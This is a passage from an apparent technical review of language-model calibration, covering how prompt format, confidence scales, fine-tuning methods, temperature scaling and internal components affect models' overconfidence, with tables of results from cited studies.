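A smaller effect remains when nobody tells the model who wrote an answer. Kim and Kang inserted answers into the slot where the model normally writes its guess and let it write only the probability. On questions the model had got wrong, its stated confidence was 0.044 higher for its own wrong answer than for another model's. A model already assigns a high probability to an answer it would give, so it could show this preference without recognizing the answer as its own. That explanation cannot account for the results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who compared identical answers.

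Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models rated their own samples as more plausible than answers from elsewhere. They also pointed out that a language model usually has no explicit way to distinguish its own tokens from someone else's. A chat template provides one, which may be why the markup matters as much as it does for direct requests.

### Lettered options and "none of the above"

Listing options changes the question from "Is this right?" to "Which of these is best?" Suppose a model would give one name a 30% chance of being right, three others a combined 10%, and all remaining names 60%. If the prompt lists only the first four names, the first gets 30 out of 40, or 75%. That confidence is correct if one of the four must be right, but far too high if the true answer may be missing.

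Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration depended on the answer options in base models with up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed lettered options, answer-token confidence was well calibrated, and adding five worked examples improved calibration further. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got worse. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not help.

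Newer chat models had the same weakness. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU questions and replaced the correct option with "none of the above". Accuracy typically fell by 30% to 50%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 90.1% to 60.3%. When the phrase replaced a wrong option instead, scores stayed close to normal, so the difficulty was in rejecting all the other options rather than in the mere presence of the phrase. GPT-4o mini chose "none of the above" only 47.6% of the time when it was the correct answer, even though the model's answer-token confidence was on average just 0.03 lower than on the original questions.

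The most recent results are mixed. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested three decision models, including GPT-6 Luna Decisions, on lists with no correct choice. Without a "none of the above" option, the models' mean confidence in their choices was 0.49 to 0.71 on HotpotQA and 0.74 to 0.87 on two other datasets. When they had that option, they picked it for 93% to 100% of the lists made of random choices. On ECtHR, a set of human rights cases, they picked it for only 7% to 37% of the lists made of the dataset's own wrong choices. Recent models can evidently reject a list of plainly irrelevant options, but they often fail to reject a list of plausible ones.

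Answer lists with no correct option do cause overconfidence, but they cannot explain the GPT-4 result or the table of six models above. Those tests used the same options before and after post-training, and one option was always correct. Lettered options can also make measurements more stable. Kim and Kang found that changing the prompt altered the comparison between stated and token confidence far less with lettered options than with free-text answers. The change in ECE was at most 0.057 in four of their five models, but reached 0.343 in Qwen3.5-9B.

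### Percentages and other scales

When a prompt asks for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, models use very few of the numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95 and was right in 85% of those cases. Overall, the ECE of stated confidence ranged from 0.08 for GPT-5.2 to 0.17 for Qwen3-30B.

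To test whether the scale itself was responsible, Dai and Wang changed its end points and kept the rest of the prompt the same. On a scale from 60 to 100, models still clustered near the top instead of spreading their replies over the new range. A reply of 95 is 95% of the way up the usual scale but only 87.5% of the way from 60 to 100. If a model writes 95 on both scales, the number reflects habit more than a position on the scale.

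Every model had higher metacognitive efficiency when it rated its confidence from 0 to 20 rather than from 0 to 100. Metacognitive efficiency measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, relative to how well the model does the task. It rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. These are modest gains in discrimination, not calibration, so they do not show that a different scale would correct overconfidence.

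Asking for more than one answer has a larger effect. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT's stated confidence on SciQ science questions had an ECE of 0.234 when it gave one guess, and 0.065 when it gave four guesses with a probability for each. Listing alternatives makes it harder to put 95% on the first. But *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), reviewing later work, notes that the confidences of several candidates often add up to more than 1. Asking for probabilities that must add up to 1 reduced calibration error on several question sets, but increased it for Qwen3-4B on olympiad mathematics.

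Calibration can also depend on whether the prompt asks for uncertainty or confidence. *CritiCal* (2025) asked five models either for their uncertainty about a question or for their confidence in a specific answer. Asking for uncertainty gave lower ECE on open-ended questions, while asking for confidence did better on multiple-choice ones.

### Stated confidence against probabilities

Papers usually cite Tian and colleagues for the claim that chat models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their probabilities. The models they tested are now obsolete, but later papers still rely on the result. The table gives the ECE of the models' probabilities, then the ECE of the confidence they stated as a percentage for a single guess.

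| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140, 0.068 | 0.256, 0.234 | 0.451, 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.024 | 0.219, 0.201 | 0.445, 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074, 0.049 | 0.216, 0.265 | 0.432, 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072 | 0.181, 0.204 | 0.409, 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151, 0.071 | 0.266, 0.196 | 0.405, 0.386 |

Stated confidence did better in 12 of the 15 comparisons, but often only slightly. More importantly, the "probabilities" it was compared with came from sampled answers. Token probabilities were not available for most of these models, so Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues are among those who cite the study as a comparison with token probabilities, which it did not test in this table.

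The advantage also depended on when ChatGPT was asked for its confidence. When it answered first and stated its confidence in a second turn, its ECE rose from 0.068 to 0.131 on TriviaQA and from 0.234 to 0.340 on SciQ. By then the answer was already in the conversation as the model's own, so the increase is consistent with the ownership results, although the two prompts also differed in other ways.

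In newer models, token probabilities mostly give better confidence estimates than stated confidence does, the reverse of the 2023 result. In all six post-trained models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested with a chat template, P(True) had a lower ECE than stated percentages for the same answers, averaging 0.288 against 0.608. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that stated confidence usually does worse than token probabilities in models trained with reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B both before and after GRPO training.

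Even for the same answers, whether stated or token confidence looks more reliable can depend on the prompt used to measure token probabilities. Kim and Kang measured these probabilities after different prompts. Token confidence had an AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both cases, so it ranked the answers better than token confidence in the first and worse in the second. Changing the prompt also changed which kind of confidence had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

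### The wording of the question

Kim and Kang also tested which part of the prompt mattered. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's turn to the start of the assistant's turn barely changed the AUROC of token confidence, which went from 0.568 to 0.549. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised it to 0.722. The instruction thus mattered much more than where the markup divided the text. This is a reason for caution about the template effect in the table of six models, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed the instruction and the markup together.

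A request for a short answer could help simply because it makes a short answer likely, so rewording a question without changing its meaning is a cleaner test of sensitivity to the prompt. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, ran this test on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, an old model. They drew 12 answers to each question, either all from one wording or two from each of six paraphrases. They measured how widely the answers varied in meaning, which is related to sampled-answer confidence, and used that spread to predict whether an answer was right.

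| Question set and model | AUROC, one wording | AUROC, six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, base | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| TriviaQA, chat | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions, base | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Natural Questions, chat | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Paraphrasing the question barely changed the base model's AUROC, but it improved the chat model's enough to close about half the gap between them. The chat model could repeat the same wrong answer when the wording stayed fixed, then give a different answer when the question was reworded. Cox and colleagues call the improvement "calibration", but AUROC measures discrimination, so the result does not show that paraphrasing reduces overconfidence.

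It does suggest that the prompt and post-training interact as causes, with something in post-training making the chat model's confidence more sensitive to the prompt. Kim and Kang's results also support this. Changing the text before an answer moved the ECE comparison by 0.287 on average in post-trained models and by 0.140 in their base versions. The base figure is less certain, since three of the five base models followed the requested format on fewer than 40% of the questions and Kim and Kang had to discard the rest. If the interaction is real, better prompts can reduce the error in a finished chat model, but they cannot explain why it became so sensitive to prompts.

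## Why fine-tuning on examples harms calibration in some studies and repairs it in others

The explanations make opposite predictions about supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses new examples but the same loss as pretraining. If that loss makes a model calibrated, the model should stay calibrated after SFT. If instruction tuning or the choice of examples harms calibration, calibration should already be worse after SFT, before developers use any rewards.

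Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has harmed calibration in some studies and repaired it in others, including in chat models that were already overconfident. The studies differ in their starting models, their examples and the kind of confidence they measured.

### Damage to a base model

The most detailed evidence of harm dates from 2023, when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a now-obsolete base model. They compared two datasets of instructions with answers. Alpaca has 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 seed tasks, and the OpenAssistant set has about 11,000 exchanges that volunteers wrote. They sampled both sets to the same size and trained for three epochs, or passes over the data. They also compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with LoRA, which trains only a small adapter.

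The study used the same token probabilities and three tests as for the Pythia models: ordinary text, names in Wikipedia passages and MMLU. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration most, and the OpenAssistant data harmed it less. Calibration got worse with more epochs in almost every run, although with LoRA the change was often only about 0.001. Accuracy stayed roughly stable, so changes in accuracy cannot explain the increases in ECE.

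MMLU was a partial exception. After one epoch, the model trained on OpenAssistant data was better calibrated than the original LLaMA, and so was the model trained on Alpaca with LoRA. With the OpenAssistant data, ECE rose quickly in later epochs. The loss function and the examples stayed the same throughout that run, so the later harm probably came from overfitting, which a proper loss does not prevent. Measuring the loss on held-out examples would have helped test this, but Zhu and colleagues tracked only ECE and accuracy.

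Zhu and colleagues' comparisons of data and method are less well controlled. Alpaca and OpenAssistant differ in subject, style and who wrote them. The researchers blame Alpaca's lack of variety, because its responses formed tight clusters when plotted by meaning, but they call this explanation mostly intuition. The LoRA runs used a learning rate 15 times higher than full fine-tuning did. A higher rate would normally make a model fit its examples faster, so LoRA's milder effect is more likely due to its having fewer trainable weights.

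None of the three tests resembled the training examples either. Cross-entropy on instructions trains a model to give the right probabilities for responses to instructions, but does nothing to keep its probabilities right for names in Wikipedia. These results count against the claim that SFT always preserves calibration, but not against the theory that a proper loss calibrates a model on the kind of data it trains on.

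### A base model that stayed calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral 7B with two tuned versions of it from the Zephyr project, one with SFT on instructions and one with SFT followed by DPO. They measured calibration using sampled-answer confidence on full-sentence answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated.

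Comparing the base model with the SFT version isolates the effect of SFT as a whole. The result is evidence that a model can learn to follow instructions without becoming badly overconfident in its sampled answers. Comparing the SFT version with the DPO version is less informative, because the DPO step changes the data as well as the loss and adds more training. The evidence comes from only one base model and its fine-tuned versions, and it doesn't cover hedges or stated confidence, which unhedged examples should affect most.

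The theory also does not strictly predict this result, because it covers questions like those in the training data, and the test questions were trivia and mathematics problems, not samples from Zephyr's instruction data. The fine-tuning may have been too light to disturb what the model had learned in pretraining.

Tan and colleagues found that SFT made Olmo 2 worse calibrated, which seems to conflict with this result, but they measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in a response. Suppose a base model words the same answer in five ways and its fine-tuned version always uses one. The token probabilities rise, but the share of samples that give that answer can stay the same. SFT that standardizes wording could therefore raise confidence measured from token probabilities without changing confidence measured from sampled answers. Nobody has used both measures on the same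 base and fine-tuned models, so this is only a possible explanation.

### Three training methods on the same questions

*Know When You're Wrong* reports the largest repair. It trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO and DPO on 35,000 examples from seven tasks. It measured answer-token confidence on the four tasks with fixed labels. On the other three (GSM8K mathematics problems, and TriviaQA with and without supporting documents), it measured P(True), with "yes" and "no" in place of "true" and "false". The table shows the average results for each kind of confidence.

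| Training | Accuracy, all tasks | Answer-token: ECE, AUROC | P(True): ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.165, 0.795 | 0.161, 0.822 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.022, 0.857 | 0.049, 0.910 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.139, 0.778 | 0.131, 0.851 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.120, 0.791 | 0.114, 0.777 |

Averaged over all seven tasks, SFT cut ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. GRPO also lowered ECE, to 0.135, and barely changed AUROC, from 0.806 to 0.809, which fits poorly with the abstract's statement that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". The paper attributes GRPO's lower ECE to higher accuracy. This is plausible for the average, since accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points and ECE fell by 2.8. But on TriviaQA without documents, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points while ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191.

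Each model's answers on that test are sorted by confidence into ten equal groups, and the table shows the middle four. Each cell gives the mean P(True), then the accuracy.

| Group, from lowest confidence | Before training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 0.977, 34% | 0.312, 23% | 0.000, 30% |
| Fifth | 1.000, 45% | 0.457, 44% | 0.011, 44% |
| Sixth | 1.000, 59% | 0.644, 64% | 0.959, 67% |
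| Seventh | 1.000, 74% | 0.784, 81% | 1.000, 79% |

In GRPO training, the model earned 1 point for each correct judgment of whether an answer was right. This reward favours always giving the likelier verdict, which is "yes" if the answer has more than a 50% chance of being right and "no" if it has less. SFT used cross-entropy on the same judgments, which favours a probability of "yes" equal to that chance. The GRPO model's confidence jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as accuracy passes 50%, while the SFT model's confidence rises with accuracy.

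GRPO removed the average overconfidence on this test, lowering mean P(True) from 0.72 to 0.50, slightly below the accuracy of 54%, but large errors remained in both directions. This pattern is better evidence for the loss explanation than the study's averages, because SFT and GRPO used the same kind of right-or-wrong judgments and each produced the distribution of confidence that its objective favours.

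The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary instruction tuning. The starting model's confidence was already extreme after earlier reinforcement learning, so GRPO could do little further harm. The examples came from the training splits of the tested benchmarks and included the yes-or-no question used as the measure, so SFT gave the model direct practice at the test. The three methods also used different amounts of data, since each DPO step used 16 pairs and each SFT step used 32 examples.

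### Labels before and after reasoning

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether fine-tuning repairs calibration only on the training tasks or also on unseen datasets. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on either 500 questions from CommonsenseQA or 500 messages from OpenAI Moderation, which the model had to label safe or unsafe. The unseen datasets were OpenBookQA and XSTest, another set of messages to label. Each cell gives accuracy, then the ECE of answer-token confidence, averaged over the three model sizes.

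| Test set | Before training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0%, 0.226 | 76.3%, 0.074 | 79.8%, 0.187 |
| OpenBookQA (unseen) | 86.3%, 0.123 | 86.9%, 0.046 | 91.1%, 0.077 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.4%, 0.193 | 86.5%, 0.042 | 88.5%, 0.113 |
| XSTest (unseen) | 79.8%, 0.189 | 83.0%, 0.090 | 84.6%, 0.153 |

SFT reduced ECE on every set. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, far too little to explain the drop in ECE. With GRPO, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell in all four rows, so the accuracy gain is enough to explain the lower ECE.

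But the SFT models also gave a label immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. To see what the label's probability means after reasoning, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the models before fine-tuning. The label had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to almost 100% of them. The researchers then replaced the reasoning with text from another question that supported a different label. The models switched to that label in 92% to 100% of cases, and still gave it a probability close to 1. After reasoning, the label's probability mostly measures how clearly the text points to a conclusion, and is only weak evidence that the conclusion is right.

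Much of the gap between SFT and GRPO could therefore come from whether confidence was read before or after reasoning. Separating these effects would require an SFT model that reasons or a GRPO model that doesn't, and the study had neither. SFT also ran for 5 epochs and GRPO for 20, at different learning rates. The researchers chose each model's checkpoint by its performance on the test set, which could have hidden harm that appeared late in training, as Zhu and colleagues saw.

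In another experiment, they kept the reasoning and applied the GRPO reward to every token except the label, which they trained with cross-entropy. The target was the model's own label when that label was right, and an equal probability for every option when it was wrong. ECE was lower than with ordinary GRPO, at 0.131 instead of 0.187 on CommonsenseQA and 0.076 instead of 0.113 on OpenAI Moderation. This is cleaner evidence that cross-entropy can reduce overconfidence, though the new targets also contained information that ordinary labels lack about which of the model's own answers were wrong.

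### Training on confidence targets

SFT can also change the confidence that a model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, drew 50 solutions from Qwen3-8B for each of about 37,000 mathematics problems. They then replaced the confidence stated in each solution with

target = 0.5 × (share of the 50 solutions that were right) + 0.5 × (1 if this solution was right, 0 if it was wrong)

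If the model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, the target confidence is 0.80 for a correct solution and 0.30 for a wrong one. The average target over all attempts is 0.60, which matches the success rate. The model learned the confidence values from all the solutions but the reasoning only from correct ones.

On eight mathematics benchmarks, this training lowered the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.344 to 0.142 and raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.799, while accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.5%. On eight non-mathematics benchmarks, ECE fell from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612. Outside mathematics, then, the training improved the overall level of confidence but made confidence slightly less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. RLVR from the same starting model, with no reward for calibration, resulted in an ECE of 0.315 on the mathematics benchmarks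 and 0.515 on the others.

SFT has an advantage here because it can teach numbers that the model almost never writes. Before training, fewer than 5% of the responses from Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 0.5. Wang and colleagues show that if a model writes a particular value with probability π, the slope of the expected reward with respect to that value's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is

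π × (reward for this value − average reward)

In their analysis, rewards differ by at most 1, so a value that the model writes 1% of the time has a slope of at most 0.01. In SFT, an example with that value as its target has a slope of 1 − π, where π is the model's probability of writing the value, so the slope is 0.99. A reward that favours honest confidence can therefore take a long time to change a model that nearly always writes 95%.

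Cross-entropy on written numbers teaches the model how often each number appears rather than which single number is best. Suppose the model can't tell its right solutions from its wrong ones on the problem it solves 60% of the time. The loss is lowest if it writes 0.80 in 60% of cases and 0.30 in the rest. Its average confidence is then correct, at 0.60, but it is right 60% of the time whichever number it writes, so the ECE on such problems is 0.24.

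### Matching the examples to the test

These results suggest that the studies differ because cross-entropy calibrates a model to the frequencies in its training examples, which may not match those in the test. SFT should help calibration when answers that look equally likely to the model are right as often in the examples as in the test. It should hurt when the examples are narrow, when the model trains on them repeatedly until it memorizes them, or when they require facts it never learned. It should also hurt when developers select questions that the model already answers correctly, as Wang, Shi and colleagues found on OpenBookQA, even though the training and test questions came from the same source.

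The mathematics study offers a test of this idea because the researchers deliberately changed the distribution of its training data. In the original pool, 61% of the confidence targets were exactly 0 or 1. To teach the model a wider range of confidence levels, the researchers drew the same number of solutions for each of 100 target values, so 0 and 1 together made up only 2% of the final set. The average target was 0.50, and half of the solutions were wrong. A model calibrated to these examples should be underconfident on easy tests and overconfident on hard ones.

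| Test set | Accuracy after SFT | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 0.034 | 0.306 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 0.133 | 0.141 |
| OlympiadBench | 60.5% | 0.333 | 0.116 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 55.8% | 0.406 | 0.352 |
| TriviaQA | 55.5% | 0.369 | 0.152 |
| AIME 2025 | 35.8% | 0.528 | 0.066 |
| WebQuestions | 23.1% | 0.718 | 0.301 |
| PopQA | 21.1% | 0.641 | 0.257 |

The prediction holds best on GSM8K, where SFT left a well-calibrated model much worse calibrated. The model got only 5.4% of the problems wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.054 of the final ECE of 0.306, and the rest must be underconfidence. Calibration error was also high on the two sets with the lowest accuracy, and mostly lower in between. LiveBench does not fit, since its accuracy was close to one half and its ECE stayed at 0.352. Wang and colleagues report that balancing the targets left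 calibration about the same, which is evidence against balancing being the only cause.

The targets that Yaldiz and colleagues used provide a numerical check. Suppose a label is right with probability q and there are K options. The target for the chosen label is 1 when it is right and 1/K when it is wrong, so cross-entropy is lowest at the average target

q + (1 − q)/K

The method should therefore leave the model overconfident by (1 − q)/K. With two labels and the reported accuracies, the formula gives 0.056 on OpenAI Moderation and 0.073 on XSTest, where the measured ECEs were 0.076 and 0.103. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, it gives 0.043, and the measured ECE was 0.131. The targets seem to explain most of the remaining error in the moderation tasks and about a third of it on CommonsenseQA.

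A simpler explanation for many of these results may be that the studies started from different models. Zhu and colleagues and Nakkiran and colleagues started from base models, while the three studies that found repairs started from overconfident chat models. Calibration error that is already low can't fall much, while a large, uniform excess of confidence is easy to remove, as Shen's correction of small models showed. But the base models learned from general instructions and the chat models from tasks close to the test, so the starting model and the match between examples and test changed together. The GSM8K result favours matching as the explanation, because SFT on mismatched targets raised a chat model's low ECE ninefold. However, that result comes from one benchmark and concerns only stated confidence.

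Testing the missing combination could refute the idea of matching. Researchers would train a calibrated base model for one epoch on varied questions from the same source as the test, without selecting them by whether the model knows the answer, and check that the loss on held-out questions was still falling. If answer-token or sampled-answer confidence still clearly exceeded accuracy, a mismatch between examples and test could not explain this, and instruction tuning itself would be the likelier cause. They would have to define a match before seeing the results, for example as equal accuracy on the training and test questions before fine-tuning. Otherwise anyone could explain away the overconfidence by calling the examples too narrow.

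## Whether models lose knowledge of their errors or misreport it

The explanations also differ on whether an overconfident model still contains information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong. If training only sharpens probabilities or changes how the model words its confidence, that information survives and a simple correction should recover it, but no correction can recover the information if training destroys it.

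Sharpening should leave the ranking of answers mostly unchanged. A reward for confident wording could make every stated confidence the same, but it doesn't have to affect the model's internal signals. If the cause is missing knowledge or limited capacity, those signals should be weak too. ECE can't distinguish these cases, so splitting the Brier score into its three parts is more useful.

### The three parts of the Brier score

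Suppose we group a model's answers by confidence. Let c be a group's confidence, a its accuracy, w its share of all the answers, and A the model's overall accuracy. Then

Brier score = sum of w(c − a)² − sum of w(a − A)² + A(1 − A)

The first term, reliability, is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so despite its name a lower value is better. The second, resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between groups, and a higher value is better. The third, uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy and equals the score of a model that gives every answer a confidence of A. The equation is exact if all answers in a group have the same confidence, and approximate if a group spans a range of confidences.

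Two hypothetical models are each right 60% of the time. Each gives half its answers a confidence of 0.95 and the other half 0.75.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0.95 confidence | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy at 0.75 confidence | 40% | 60% |
| ECE | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reliability | 0.0725 | 0.0725 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.2725 | 0.3125 |
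| Brier score after the best correction | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The models are equally overconfident, but a strictly increasing function of confidence can correct only model A. It replaces 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.75 with 0.40, which keeps the answers in the same order. For model B, such a function would keep one group's confidence above the other's even though both groups are equally accurate. The best correction gives every answer a confidence of 0.60. This brings ECE to zero, but confidence still doesn't help identify the errors.

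Model B's hidden states, the internal activations it computes at each token, might still separate right answers from wrong ones even though its confidence does not. In that case, the repair would be to estimate confidence from the hidden states, because rescaling the existing scores cannot add information. Confidence can also be informative but reversed. The GRPO model that Li and colleagues tested had higher first-token confidence on problems it would fail than on problems it would solve, so no increasing function of that confidence could have repaired it.

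### Repair with one temperature

If training has only sharpened a model's probabilities, a temperature above 1 should reverse the sharpening. Temperature scaling divides the model's logits by a fixed number before converting them to probabilities. On a two-option question, a temperature of 2.5 turns a confidence of 0.95 into 0.76. The model's preferred option stays the same, so its accuracy does too. With more than two options, temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence, but it usually largely preserves the ranking.

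In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether adjusting the temperature could fix the calibration of a model trained with RLHF. The model's answer-token confidence at first looked very poorly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three evaluations. They described this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

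The formula for the RLHF optimum shows when one temperature is enough. Suppose the reward for an answer is k times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model, plus a constant for each prompt. The optimal model's probabilities are then proportional to

π_ref^(1 + k/β)

and a temperature of 1 + k/β restores the reference model exactly. A temperature of 2.5 would correspond to a k/β of 1.5. If the reward also depends on something unrelated to the reference probabilities, such as a preference for a particular style, some distortion remains. If k differs between tasks, each task needs its own temperature.

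The best temperature seems to vary widely between tasks. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) found this in Llama 2 Chat 70B, now an old model, although one temperature for all tasks was a strong baseline. The method that improved calibration on every task fitted a separate temperature to each, based on how far the chat model's probabilities had moved from the base model's. This is consistent with sharpening by different amounts on different tasks, but the method works only where the base model is well calibrated.

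In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test on four preference-trained models. They measured answer-token confidence on a mixture of MMLU and three other multiple-choice sets, and fitted one temperature for each model, either on similar questions or on Alpaca's general instructions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | No correction | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from similar questions |
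|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tülu | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that a temperature fitted on one kind of data does not transfer to another. The first column of corrections supports this, since it made two of the four models worse. But Alpaca consists of open-ended responses, so this was a large change of task. The last column shows that a single temperature can remove most of the error across a mixture of four question sets, although errors in opposite directions on different sets could partly cancel in the total.

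These results concern only reliability. A high enough temperature could also give a low ECE to model B, described above, and the study reports neither AUROC nor the components of the Brier score. The study shows that the models' overconfidence was mostly an error of scale, but not how much information about errors their probabilities contained.

Temperature scaling also cannot lower a stated confidence of 0.9 below 0.5, because it only shrinks the log-odds towards zero. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, found that the stated confidence of Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, had an ECE of 0.568. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.302, while Platt scaling, which can also shift the log-odds, reduced it to 0.008. If temperature scaling fails, that is therefore not evidence that information has been lost, because a correction with one more parameter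 may succeed.

### How a model arrives at a stated confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that stated confidence mostly does not reflect the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If it did, sharpening those probabilities would also inflate stated confidence. They asked Gemma 3 27B trivia questions and then had it choose a phrase for its confidence. Six measures based on token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the newline just after the answer explained 38%.

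Researchers tested where the model computes its confidence by changing its activations one position at a time. Adding a direction associated with high confidence to the activations at the newline raised the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model states its confidence, the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35. The same change had no effect at the token after the newline.

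They also copied the newline activations from a question the model answered with low confidence into one it answered with high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The model thus appears to assess an answer as soon as it is complete, before reaching the request for confidence, and to retrieve the result later. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the question and answer, the stated confidence changed no more often than in a control. With a shorter prompt, blocking the last token's attention to the newline changed the first token of the stated confidence in about 21% of cases, roughly twice as often as in the control.

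Changes at the token just before the answer, from which the model generates the answer's first token, did not affect stated confidence. So sharpened answer probabilities and inflated stated confidence can be separate faults, perhaps with separate causes.

### Components that inflate stated confidence

Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They had the chat models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B answer questions and then state a confidence from 0 to 99. They measured the bias toward high numbers by subtracting the average logit of six low numbers from that of six high ones.

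They then replaced confident wrong answers in the prompt with the right answers and kept the cases where this sharply reduced the preference for high numbers. They compared activations before and after the replacement to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the preference. Removing the 3,000 strongest connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference on two sets of factual questions.

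Next they edited the ten most influential components in two ways while the model stated its confidence. Mean ablation replaced each component's output with its average from the prompts containing right answers. Steering subtracted part of the average difference between the original and altered prompts. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence on all the questions, including those the models answered correctly.

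| Model and questions | Unedited | Mean ablation | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Natural Questions | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Natural Questions | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

The last column somewhat overstates the improvement because it uses the steering strength that gave the lowest ECE on the same questions. Even so, the edits are good evidence that these components cause much of the overconfidence. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, steering also cut ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068.

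The largest improvement is less impressive by Brier score. If nearly all of Llama's stated confidences on PopQA were above 0.5, temperature scaling could at best lower them to 0.5, so the remaining ECE of 0.302 implies an accuracy of about 20%. At that accuracy, a constant confidence of 0.20 would have a Brier score of 0.16, and mean ablation produced 0.161. Mean ablation therefore removed the overconfidence but left almost no resolution, meaning that the stated confidences barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Weaker steering had a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146), so it preserved a little of that information.

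A control experiment suggests why the edits mainly changed the level of confidence. On PopQA, Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-3B's wrong answers with other text:

| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|
| The right answer | −8.50 |
| Another name for the right answer | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | −7.71 |
| An unrelated answer of similar length | −8.68 |

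Replacing a wrong answer with another wrong one lowered confidence almost as much as replacing it with the right one. The components apparently respond to whether the model gave the answer, which fits the ownership results, and hardly at all to whether the answer is right. Only three of the top ten are also among the top ten components involved in recalling the answer. This supports the view that stated confidence is an inaccurate report of what the model contains.

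Suppressing the components that carry overconfidence doesn't identify which stage of training caused it. Any training that raises stated confidence has to work through some set of components, and suppressing them would lower stated confidence whatever had raised it. Zhao and colleagues studied only finished chat models, and they suggest comparing pretrained, fine-tuned and RLHF versions next.

### Reading confidence from hidden states

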